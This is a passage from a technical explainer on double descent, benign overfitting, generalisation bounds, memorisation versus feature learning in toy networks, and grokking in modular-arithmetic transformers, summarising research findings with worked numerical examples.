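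The training procedure includes the network's design, the optimiser and the length of training, so training a network for longer raises its effective complexity even if its size stays the same. Effective complexity is measured as a number of training examples. The hypothesis is that when this number is well below or well above the actual number of examples, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower the test error. When the two numbers are close, raising effective complexity might lower or raise the test error.

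They tested this on image classifiers and on transformers that translate between languages. In many of the image experiments they added label noise, by giving a fixed share of the training images a random wrong label. Some of their results were:

| Task and network | Label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
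| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| German to English, transformer | None | Yes | No |

CIFAR-10 has 10 categories of image and CIFAR-100 has 100. ResNet18 is a standard image classifier, and the researchers changed its size by making its layers narrower. Without label noise, the CIFAR-10 curve had a plateau near the threshold instead of a peak.

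The peak moved towards larger networks when the researchers added label noise, used more training examples, or randomly cropped and flipped the images. All three changes make the training data harder to fit, so a network must be larger before its effective complexity reaches the number of examples. Counting parameters would not predict the shifts caused by label noise or altered images.

Double descent can also occur over training time. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, then fell again as training continued. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the training data by the end, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early would have given a lower error. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the training data, and their test error kept falling.

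Some translation models also did worse with more data, when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs instead of 4,000. Additional data lowers the error curve overall but also moves its peak toward larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up at it. For some image classifiers the two effects roughly cancelled, so four times as many images brought no improvement.

Nakkiran and colleagues think double descent is caused by a mismatch between the data and what the model can express, rather than by label noise, which simply makes the task harder. This agrees with the condition about errors in linear regression. They suspect a similar mechanism operates in deep networks, since near the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and that fit is very sensitive to noise, but they describe the full explanation as an open question.

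Their hypothesis is also less precise than its formula suggests. They chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb, and they do not know what determines the width of the region in which a larger model can do worse. Finding the effective complexity requires training the model on datasets of different sizes. The hypothesis is therefore a guide to where a peak would be, but it does not predict whether one will occur or how high it will be.

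### Earlier discoveries

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) showed that some earlier researchers had noticed double descent. It was a short letter in reply to Belkin and colleagues, who had suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked the pattern. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data, as the number of examples grew. A year later, Opper and colleagues proved for certain settings that such a classifier performs better on either side of the point where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. In 2000, Duin published curves for real data that look much like those for random features.

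In 1998, Skurichina and Duin also showed that adding features made of random numbers can improve a classifier at the peak, much as the irrelevant third feature absorbed the recording error above. Some methods in this early work had no peak, including the linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Loog and colleagues accept that the 2019 work went significantly further, since it found the curve in neural networks and forests.

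The peak was easy to miss for practical reasons. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Random features were popular because they saved computation, which they do only when there are far fewer features than examples. In neural networks, the peak covers a narrow range of sizes, and practitioners often stop training once the test error stops improving. Many also use regularisation, which discourages extreme fits.

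### How regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss:

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

As λ shrinks to zero, the penalized solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. In the sum over directions, the penalty replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ). If σ is 0.01, the original factor is 100, but with λ = 1 the new one is about 0.01. For any σ, the new factor is at most 1/(2√λ), which limits how much a weak direction can amplify the noise. The penalty also adds some bias, because it shrinks correct coefficients too.

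Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that, with independent and normally distributed features, the best choice of λ removes the peak entirely. More data then never raises the expected error. They proved a similar result for model size, for models that see a random projection of the features. In the first setting, the best λ is ds²/r², whatever the number of examples. For 1,000 parameters with s² = 1 and r² = 5, λ is 200, and their formula gives these approximate values:

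| Examples | Excess risk without a penalty | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 909 | 10.5 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1,111 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.74 |

The penalty makes an enormous difference near the threshold but little difference far from it. In this setting, the peak therefore arises from fitting without a penalty, and having as many parameters as examples doesn't make it unavoidable. The formula for λ uses s² and r², which nobody knows in practice. But Hastie and colleagues show that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out training examples, works just as well when the dataset is large.

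The guarantee does not extend to a case Nakkiran and colleagues built with two features, one of which is rare and comes with very noisy answers. Even with the best penalty for each number of examples, the expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. A penalty is also of little use for a very large model in the case where every feature measures the same few hidden quantities, because the best λ is close to zero.

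There is no such proof for neural networks, only experiments. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, with no label noise and various strengths of weight decay, which similarly penalises large weights. With little or no weight decay, the test error had a peak, but with the best strength for each size, it fell almost steadily as the networks grew. No single strength was best at every size, so a developer who fixes the strength and changes only the network's size could still see the peak. Early stopping also removes the peak in many settings, but Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that it remained in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise, even when they stopped training at the best moment.

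## What double descent explains about generalisation and what it leaves open

A penalty on large weights can remove the peak, but it doesn't explain why networks far beyond the interpolation threshold do well on new inputs. Researchers were asking this before anyone used the term "double descent". In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels, so a frog might be labelled a truck. The networks learned these labels, even though one picture's label contained no information about another's. With the real labels, networks of the same kind classified new pictures well.

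### What the random labels ruled out

Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, set out the classical theory that this result seemed to defeat. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorem. For any learning procedure, there is some yes-or-no task that has a perfect solution but on which the procedure's expected error is at least

½ − m/(2N)

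for m examples and N possible inputs. With 20 on/off inputs, N is about a million, so after 1,000 examples the expected error on this task is still at least 49.95%. A procedure can therefore do well on some tasks only by favouring some functions over others.

The classical way to do this is to allow only a limited class of functions. Up to a constant, the theory then guarantees that

test error ≤ lowest test error in the class + √(capacity/m)

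A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If the capacity is 500 and there are 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.1. If the capacity is also 50,000, the last term is 1, and the guarantee is empty because no error rate exceeds 100%. This seems to be the case for networks that can learn random labels for their whole training set. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a class can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum for these networks.

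Capacity depends only on which functions a network can represent, and these are the same whether the labels are real or random. Capacity therefore can't explain why the test error is so different in the two cases. The experiment did not prove the theory false, since an upper limit of 100% on the error rate is compatible with any result, but a better explanation has to take into account the function that training found.

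### Fitting noise without harm

Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still does well on new inputs. The linear example shows how this can happen, because the model fitted the recording error using a useless third feature that had little effect on most predictions.

Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent by proposing that larger models can represent smoother functions that fit the data exactly, and that training tends to find them. Both conditions must hold for this explanation to work. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels. All three eventually fitted the clean and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the deepest, with six hidden layers, had a second descent. Its test loss rose as it learned the wrong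 labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 passes through the data. The networks with four and two hidden layers never recovered in this way, although Kubo and colleagues trained them for ten times as many passes, so a perfect fit to noisy labels is not sufficient for benign overfitting.

### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression doesn't conflict with the classical U-shaped curve, because the horizontal axis of these double descent plots combines two different ways of adding parameters.

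Belkin and colleagues' clearest case is their experiment with trees, which they repeated on 10,000 handwritten digits. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches a leaf, where the tree predicts the average label of the training examples in that leaf. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so the researchers switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

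Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error fell as they added leaves, then rose or levelled off. With the number of leaves fixed, test error fell as they added trees, then levelled off. The double-descent curve appeared only when they added leaves first and then switched to adding trees. By switching earlier, they could move the peak or remove it. They found the same pattern in gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

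Linear regression is a harder case because the method does not visibly change at the threshold. Curth and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the inputs to find n directions that describe how the n training examples vary. The second fits one coefficient to each direction. Beyond the threshold, additional features improve the directions, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. When they varied only the number of directions, the error followed a U-shaped curve, and when they only added features, the error only fell. Alternating between the two produced several peaks in the error, some in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

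This argument is convincing for trees, since a forest is not just a larger tree, but less so for linear regression, where the switch happens automatically once there are more features than examples. Someone who keeps adding features will still see the peak, even if the threshold does not cause the second descent.

### Effective parameters

To replace the raw parameter count, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each of these models predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels:

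prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ

They define the effective number of parameters on a set of inputs as

n × average of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For ordinary linear regression below the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters measured on the training inputs equals the raw parameter count. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so with n training examples it has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, this is 10,000 for k = 1 and 100 for k = 100.

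The same calculation applies to a forest. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each leaf contains one of them, and any new input reaches a different example in each tree.

| Trees | Total leaves | Effective number on training inputs | Effective number on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

In an ensemble of fully grown decision trees, every tree returns a training example's own label, so averaging the trees doesn't change the prediction for that example. On a new input, ten trees average ten labels. Adding trees therefore raises the raw parameter count but lowers the effective number of parameters used on new inputs. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this effective number, the curves for trees, boosting and linear regression all became roughly U-shaped.

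The distinction between training and new inputs also helps explain why statisticians missed double descent. They often measured how well a model would predict fresh labels for the same training inputs. A model that fits its data exactly returns the old label for each of these inputs, however many parameters it has, so this error can't have a second descent.

The effective number is closely related to variance. If the weights are fixed and the label noise has variance σ², the noise contributes σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²) to the variance of the prediction. Folding the curve therefore partly restates the earlier finding that variance falls beyond the threshold. The effective number also doesn't measure whether a model averages the right labels. Averaging 100 randomly chosen labels gives the same effective number as averaging the labels of the 100 nearest training points, but much worse predictions.

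### From trees to neural networks

Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question. It isn't obvious how to write a network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) gives an approximate way to do it. A trained network's output is its output before training plus the changes made by all the training steps. If each step is small, the change in output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. With a squared-error loss, the change in the weights depends on the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Working through the steps in order gives each label's total weight in the final prediction.

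In networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters used on training inputs kept rising as the networks grew. On new inputs, it fell once the networks were past the interpolation threshold. Larger networks can therefore rely on more averaging for new inputs, as larger random forests do.

The evidence covers only small networks, and Jeffares and colleagues say the calculation probably takes too much computation for very large ones, because it needs gradients for every training and test example at every step. The calculation also describes networks that are already trained and doesn't predict how much averaging a new design will do.

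Averaging the networks themselves is another way to test this idea. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) proved that a model's excess test loss is at most the sum of four terms. One is the gap between using a single best-fitting model and averaging over many models, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. They suspected that this gap produces much of the peak.

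In one experiment, image classifiers of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the best strategy was to give all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled by a noisy form of training gave a loss of 2.303 nats. With 20% label noise, the loss again peaked for single networks, but had no pronounced peak for the averaged predictions.

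This suggests that much of the peak comes from using a single fit when many conflicting ones are possible. But the sampling was approximate, and Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the other terms for real networks, so they do not claim that the gap always dominates.

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that double descent and benign overfitting need no new theory. He explains both with soft inductive biases, which allow a model to represent any solution but make it prefer some over others. His main example is a polynomial with the loss

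data fit + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when the data require them. With a penalty of this kind, a polynomial of degree 150 gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves, and it could also fit pure noise perfectly. In another test, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15, whatever the size of the training set.

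These examples show that a model doesn't have to be a neural network to fit noise and still generalise. They don't show that neural networks generalise for the same reason, because nobody gives a network a penalty so clearly suited to the task. Wilson suggests that a network's preference for some solutions over others comes partly from its size. As a network grows, flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they got a low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. This is good evidence that the details of gradient descent aren't essential, but random guessing is practical only on small problems.

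Wilson also measures how many directions in the space of weights have a sharply curved loss:

effective dimensionality = sum of λ/(λ + α)

The λs are the curvatures in different directions, and α is a constant. He reports that this sum rises up to the threshold and then falls, both in a ResNet18 and in a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall in linear regression, and they are right in at least one simple case. With one training example and d independent features of variance 1, only one direction is curved, and its λ is about d. The sum is then about d/(d + α), which rises as features are added. The measure may track double descent in some models, but it can't be the general explanation.

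### Turning a file size into a guarantee

Wilson's stronger argument is that decades-old mathematics can give guarantees for networks trained on real labels, even if the same networks are flexible enough to fit random ones. The simplest version is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible function h a share P(h) of a total of 1, with larger shares for simpler functions. For any single function, the chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). One then allows each function a chance δP(h) of failing in this way. These chances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no function fails, including the one that training picks. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) gives

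true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

The shares can be based on file size. If a trained model compresses to C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For a model of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, this limit is about 5,563. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so with 50,000 examples the gap is at most √(5,566/100,000), or about 24 percentage points.

| Compressed size | Largest gap between true and training error |
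|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 8 points |
| 1,000 bytes | 24 points |
| 10,000 bytes | 74 points |
| 100,000 bytes | 235 points (no useful guarantee) |

The guarantee is useless once the compressed network reaches about 18,000 bytes. A network with ten million weights at four bytes each takes up 40 million bytes, so it has to be compressible by a factor of more than 2,000 for the guarantee to be useful.

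Unlike capacity, this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 21,000 bytes of information. Anyone with the pictures could recover the labels from a network that had learned them all, so the network can't be compressed below that size. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy on new pictures. A network trained on real labels might compress to a much smaller size.

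PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter because they cover a set of good solutions instead of one. If 1,024 solutions are equally good and have equal prior probability, specifying the set takes 10 fewer bits than specifying one member. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The simpler bound would give this figure only if a network made no training errors and compressed to about 490 bytes.

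The bounds are much weaker for benign overfitting. Suppose a fifth of the 50,000 labels are replaced with random wrong ones. A network that fits every label has to store about 8,500 bytes of information about the noise, so the simpler bound can't guarantee a gap below 69 points. Wilson describes the generalisation of such models as reasonable, so the bound greatly overstates the risk in the case people found most puzzling.

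A useful bound gives an upper limit on one trained model's average error on new examples from the same source, however that model was produced. It does not explain why training found a compressible solution. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks are often more compressible after training, but he calls the reason an open question.

### Whether modern models show the peak

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that double descent matters much in practice. Developers usually regularise their models, which can remove the peak, and double descent generally doesn't appear in studies that compare language models or image transformers of many sizes.

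One likely reason language models haven't shown a double descent peak is that they are far from the threshold. A model with a billion weights that reads 20 billion tokens once has 20 tokens to fit for each weight. It also can't predict every next word, because many sentences could continue in several ways. In a single pass, each token is new when the model predicts it, so the training loss is almost a test loss. Repeating data could change this. If the same model reads one billion tokens 20 times, the amount of training is the same, but there is only one distinct token per weight and the model has many chances to memorise it. Studies that find no peak far from the threshold therefore don't show that a developer who repeats a small dataset will avoid one.

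Repetition can matter when training diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The developer adds noise to each training picture many times, and the model learns to predict the noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained such models on small pictures of faces, using a fixed number of noisy versions of each. As model size increased, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but stayed above its first minimum.

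The second descent was disappointing because the models were fitting many noisy versions of each training picture. If a model fits only one noisy version exactly, its function is still unconstrained nearby, and a preference for smooth functions can fill the gap sensibly. Many noisy versions surround the training picture, and fitting them means mapping each one back to it. Training then favours a solution that reproduces training pictures instead of capturing what faces look like in general, which Urfin and colleagues call malign overfitting.

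In the experiments, test loss peaked roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of noisy pictures multiplied by the number of pixels in each. With 2,048 pictures, eight noisy versions of each and 1,024 pixels per picture, that is about 17 million parameters. Practical training often uses around 2,000 noisy versions of each picture, which by the same rule would move the peak to about 4 billion parameters. Test loss starts rising at much smaller model sizes, so a developer could have serious overfitting without seeing a peak. Stopping training at the best moment removed the peak from the test loss, and larger models then did better. However, a separate measure of picture quality still had a double descent. The experiments also used only one dataset and fairly small models.

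Jeffares and van der Schaar think double descent is useful for testing broader theories. The diffusion results are a good example, because they are evidence against any theory in which a preference for simple solutions always helps. Whether that preference helps depends on which function is the simplest fit to the training data.

### One error rate, many functions

A theory that predicted the whole double descent curve would still not identify the function a network had learned. Two networks that each misclassify 500 of 10,000 test pictures have the same 5% error rate, but they might fail on the same 500 pictures or on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree about 1,000. The compression bound has the same limitation, since it gives the same guarantee to any two models with the same file size and training error.

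Networks that fit the training data equally well often make different predictions on new inputs. Researchers have found paths through the space of weights that connect separately trained networks while keeping the training loss close to zero. Wilson points out that the networks along these paths make different predictions on test inputs, so they are not the same function written with different weights. Averaging the predictions of several networks also removes the double descent peak in test error only because the networks disagree.

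An average can also hide rare failures. A mistake on one input in 10,000 adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, which is too little to see on a double-descent curve even if the mistake is dangerous. And if new inputs come from a different source, we can't tell from the curve or the bound how often the network will fail.

The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to what happens inside a network. Kubo and colleagues compared how their networks represented correctly and wrongly labelled pictures of the same class. In the later layers, the networks with four and six hidden layers separated the two groups to a similar degree, but only the one with six had a second descent. This separation may contribute to benign overfitting, but it can't fully explain it.

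Double descent also occurs in random-feature models, which don't learn features. Wilson thinks learned features are largely what sets neural networks apart, and says it is not entirely clear why networks learn them so efficiently. An explanation of double descent that works equally well for random-feature models can't show which features a deep network has learned or how it uses them to produce an output.

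## What happens inside a network as it moves from memorising to generalising

Researchers have looked inside very small networks to find out what changes when the networks get better at handling new inputs. One group varied the amount of training data. Another followed a single training run in which the network began to generalise long after it had fitted its training data perfectly.

### Storing examples instead of features

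In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) returned to the toy network that compresses a list of features into a few hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the list. Earlier experiments had used unlimited data, but here the researchers trained the network on the same T examples at each of 50,000 steps. Each example had 10,000 possible features, each absent with probability 0.999, so about ten were present. The researchers scaled every example to length 1 and used two hidden units so that they could plot the results.

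With few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden activations for the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network had stored whole examples in superposition, as if each were a feature. This works because two random examples share only 0.01 features on average, so they are nearly perpendicular.

The arithmetic is the same as for the pentagon of features. With T examples, the activations for each one need a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)) for the bias to cancel the interference between neighbouring corners. That is 1.45 for five examples and 46 for thirty. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorise any number of perpendicular examples this way, but the activations would have to get longer as the number of examples grew.

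With many thousands of examples, the network instead arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each example has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / sum over j of (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the vector of hidden activations for example i, and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. An example whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. If two examples have identical vectors and the rest are perpendicular to them, each of the two has a dimensionality of ½. If the vectors form a regular polygon with T corners, one example at each corner, each example has a dimensionality of 2/T. The same formula works for features if their directions replace the hidden activations.

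In small datasets, the examples had the expected value of 2/T and the features had very low values. In large datasets, five features had high values and the examples had low ones. At sizes in between, both had low values, the plots showed no clean shape, and the test loss peaked. The peak also appeared in networks with more hidden units. There was no label noise, since the correct output was the input itself, but errors were unavoidable because two hidden units can't encode 10,000 features. Similarly, linear regression has a peak only if even the best model makes errors on the training answers.

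### How often a feature has to appear

Henighan and colleagues suggested two reasons why features replace examples at a particular dataset size. The network might run out of room for examples, for instance because weight decay penalises the large weights that big polygons require. Or each feature might have to appear several times, in different combinations, before training can separate it from the others.

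Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose experiments appear alongside the paper, tested both explanations. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the dataset size at which features appeared, which is evidence against a shortage of room. Making the features more or less common did change that size. Networks learned a feature once it had appeared about ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples if the feature is present in one example in a thousand. The pattern was less neat in networks with more hidden units, so the number of appearances may not be the whole explanation. The peak in test loss, however, was strongest when weight decay was low.

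Jermyn also repeated the original experiment. He found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes and with a much higher peak.

| | Original experiment | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Examples at which the polygons break down | about 700 | about 100 |
| Examples at which features appear | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Highest test loss between the two | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, though Henighan and colleagues suspect that a training setting differed. The differences matter little for whether the transition exists, but a lot for how harmful it is. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. The original peak was therefore only 1% worse than outputting zeros, while Jermyn's was thousands of times worse. Generalising also helped very little, because perfectly representing five of 10,000 equally important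 features removes only about 0.05% of the loss.

Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings with 1,000 features, each ten times as common. The peak moved to datasets about a tenth of the size, as Jermyn's rule predicts. Hobbhahn also found double descent with other loss functions and with an additional ReLU between the layers.

A network can represent memorised examples alongside general features. When Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network represented four features and that example, each with its own direction, and left out the fifth feature. Someone who saw only the five directions could mistake the memorised example for a general feature.

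### Generalising long after the data fit

In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that learned to fill in tables of operations, such as division modulo 97. (Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97.) Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate its size or order.

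In the main example, the network trained on half of the table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to reach the same level. The test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

The delay before generalising was longest when the network had barely enough data to generalise. In a task about combining permutations, cutting the training data by 1% near this limit increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. It did not generalise on some operations in the time allowed, and it failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the table.

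### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a network had learned. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these pairs quickly but generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

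The trained network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. With a modulus of 7 instead of 113, the numbers sit about 51.4 degrees apart, like the days of the week. To add 5 and 4, the network starts with the angles 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

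The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. This is correct, since 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The output weights then score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this position, so the correct answer scores 1.

On a single circle, the neighbours of the correct answer also score quite well. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different frequencies, where a circle's frequency is the number of turns it takes to place all the numbers.

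| Answer | One turn | Two turns | Three turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Combining circles matters much more with 113 numbers, because the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

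The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the perceptron's output that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for random guessing. They could also run these tests on every possible input.

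### Changes that come before test accuracy

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the five main frequencies in the output scores, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data computed from everything in the scores except those frequencies. It is low if the network can rely on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

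| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit therefore formed while the training and test losses were both flat. The test loss fell during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. Until then, what remained of that solution was presumably still distorting the scores on new inputs.

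These measures would not have given a warning during the first run, because the researchers needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and apply them retrospectively. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the sudden change will happen. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) adds that the three phases describe training only at a high level and do not clearly explain why training follows this course.

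Varma and colleagues proposed one reason, which the review summarises. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the one that gets the same result with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with each additional example, while the generalising (trigonometric) circuit needs about the same weights however many examples there are. They predicted from this that a network that has generalised will go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, which is called "ungrokking", and experiments confirmed it.

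Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, put more emphasis on the initial size of the weights. In their account, training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data at once, but its weights may then take a long time to shrink to that range. By changing the initial size, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. A long delay before a network generalises may therefore depend as much on the training setup as on the task.

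Grokking does not always require weight decay, however. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues used none in their main example. Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes, which predict from similar training examples, and in linear regression. They induced it on arithmetic tasks too, by adding irrelevant inputs. A theory based only on circuits would not cover all of these cases.

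### One task, several algorithms

Other networks do modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above the Clock and describe another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. For a given answer, the midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint lies on.

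This fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, one Pizza network was right only 32.8% of the time using a single circle, but 91.4% of the time using three. Each circle has different pairs on opposite sides, so when a pair fails on one circle, the others can still give the answer.

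The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by gradually strengthening attention. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% test accuracy had clearly circular representations, and the share was at most 12% in networks with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these arrangements for later study.

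These networks all got every test input right but computed the answer in different ways, so a perfect test score is not enough to identify which algorithm a network uses.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that any whole number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer fits every group. In one Pizza network, a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on how abstract the description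 is. The abstract description helps show what such networks have in common, but predicting the Pizza's errors on opposite pairs requires the detailed one.

### Whether grokking and double descent are one phenomenon

In both grokking and double descent over training time, a network first fits its training data in a way that works poorly on new inputs, and later improves. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both have the same cause. In their account, a network learns some patterns faster than others, and both phenomena occur when it first learns patterns that generalise poorly and training eventually favours a slower one that generalises well.

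Their model has three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower overfitting pattern that generalises poorly, and a slow pattern that generalises well. The share of training examples that pattern i gets right at time t is

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

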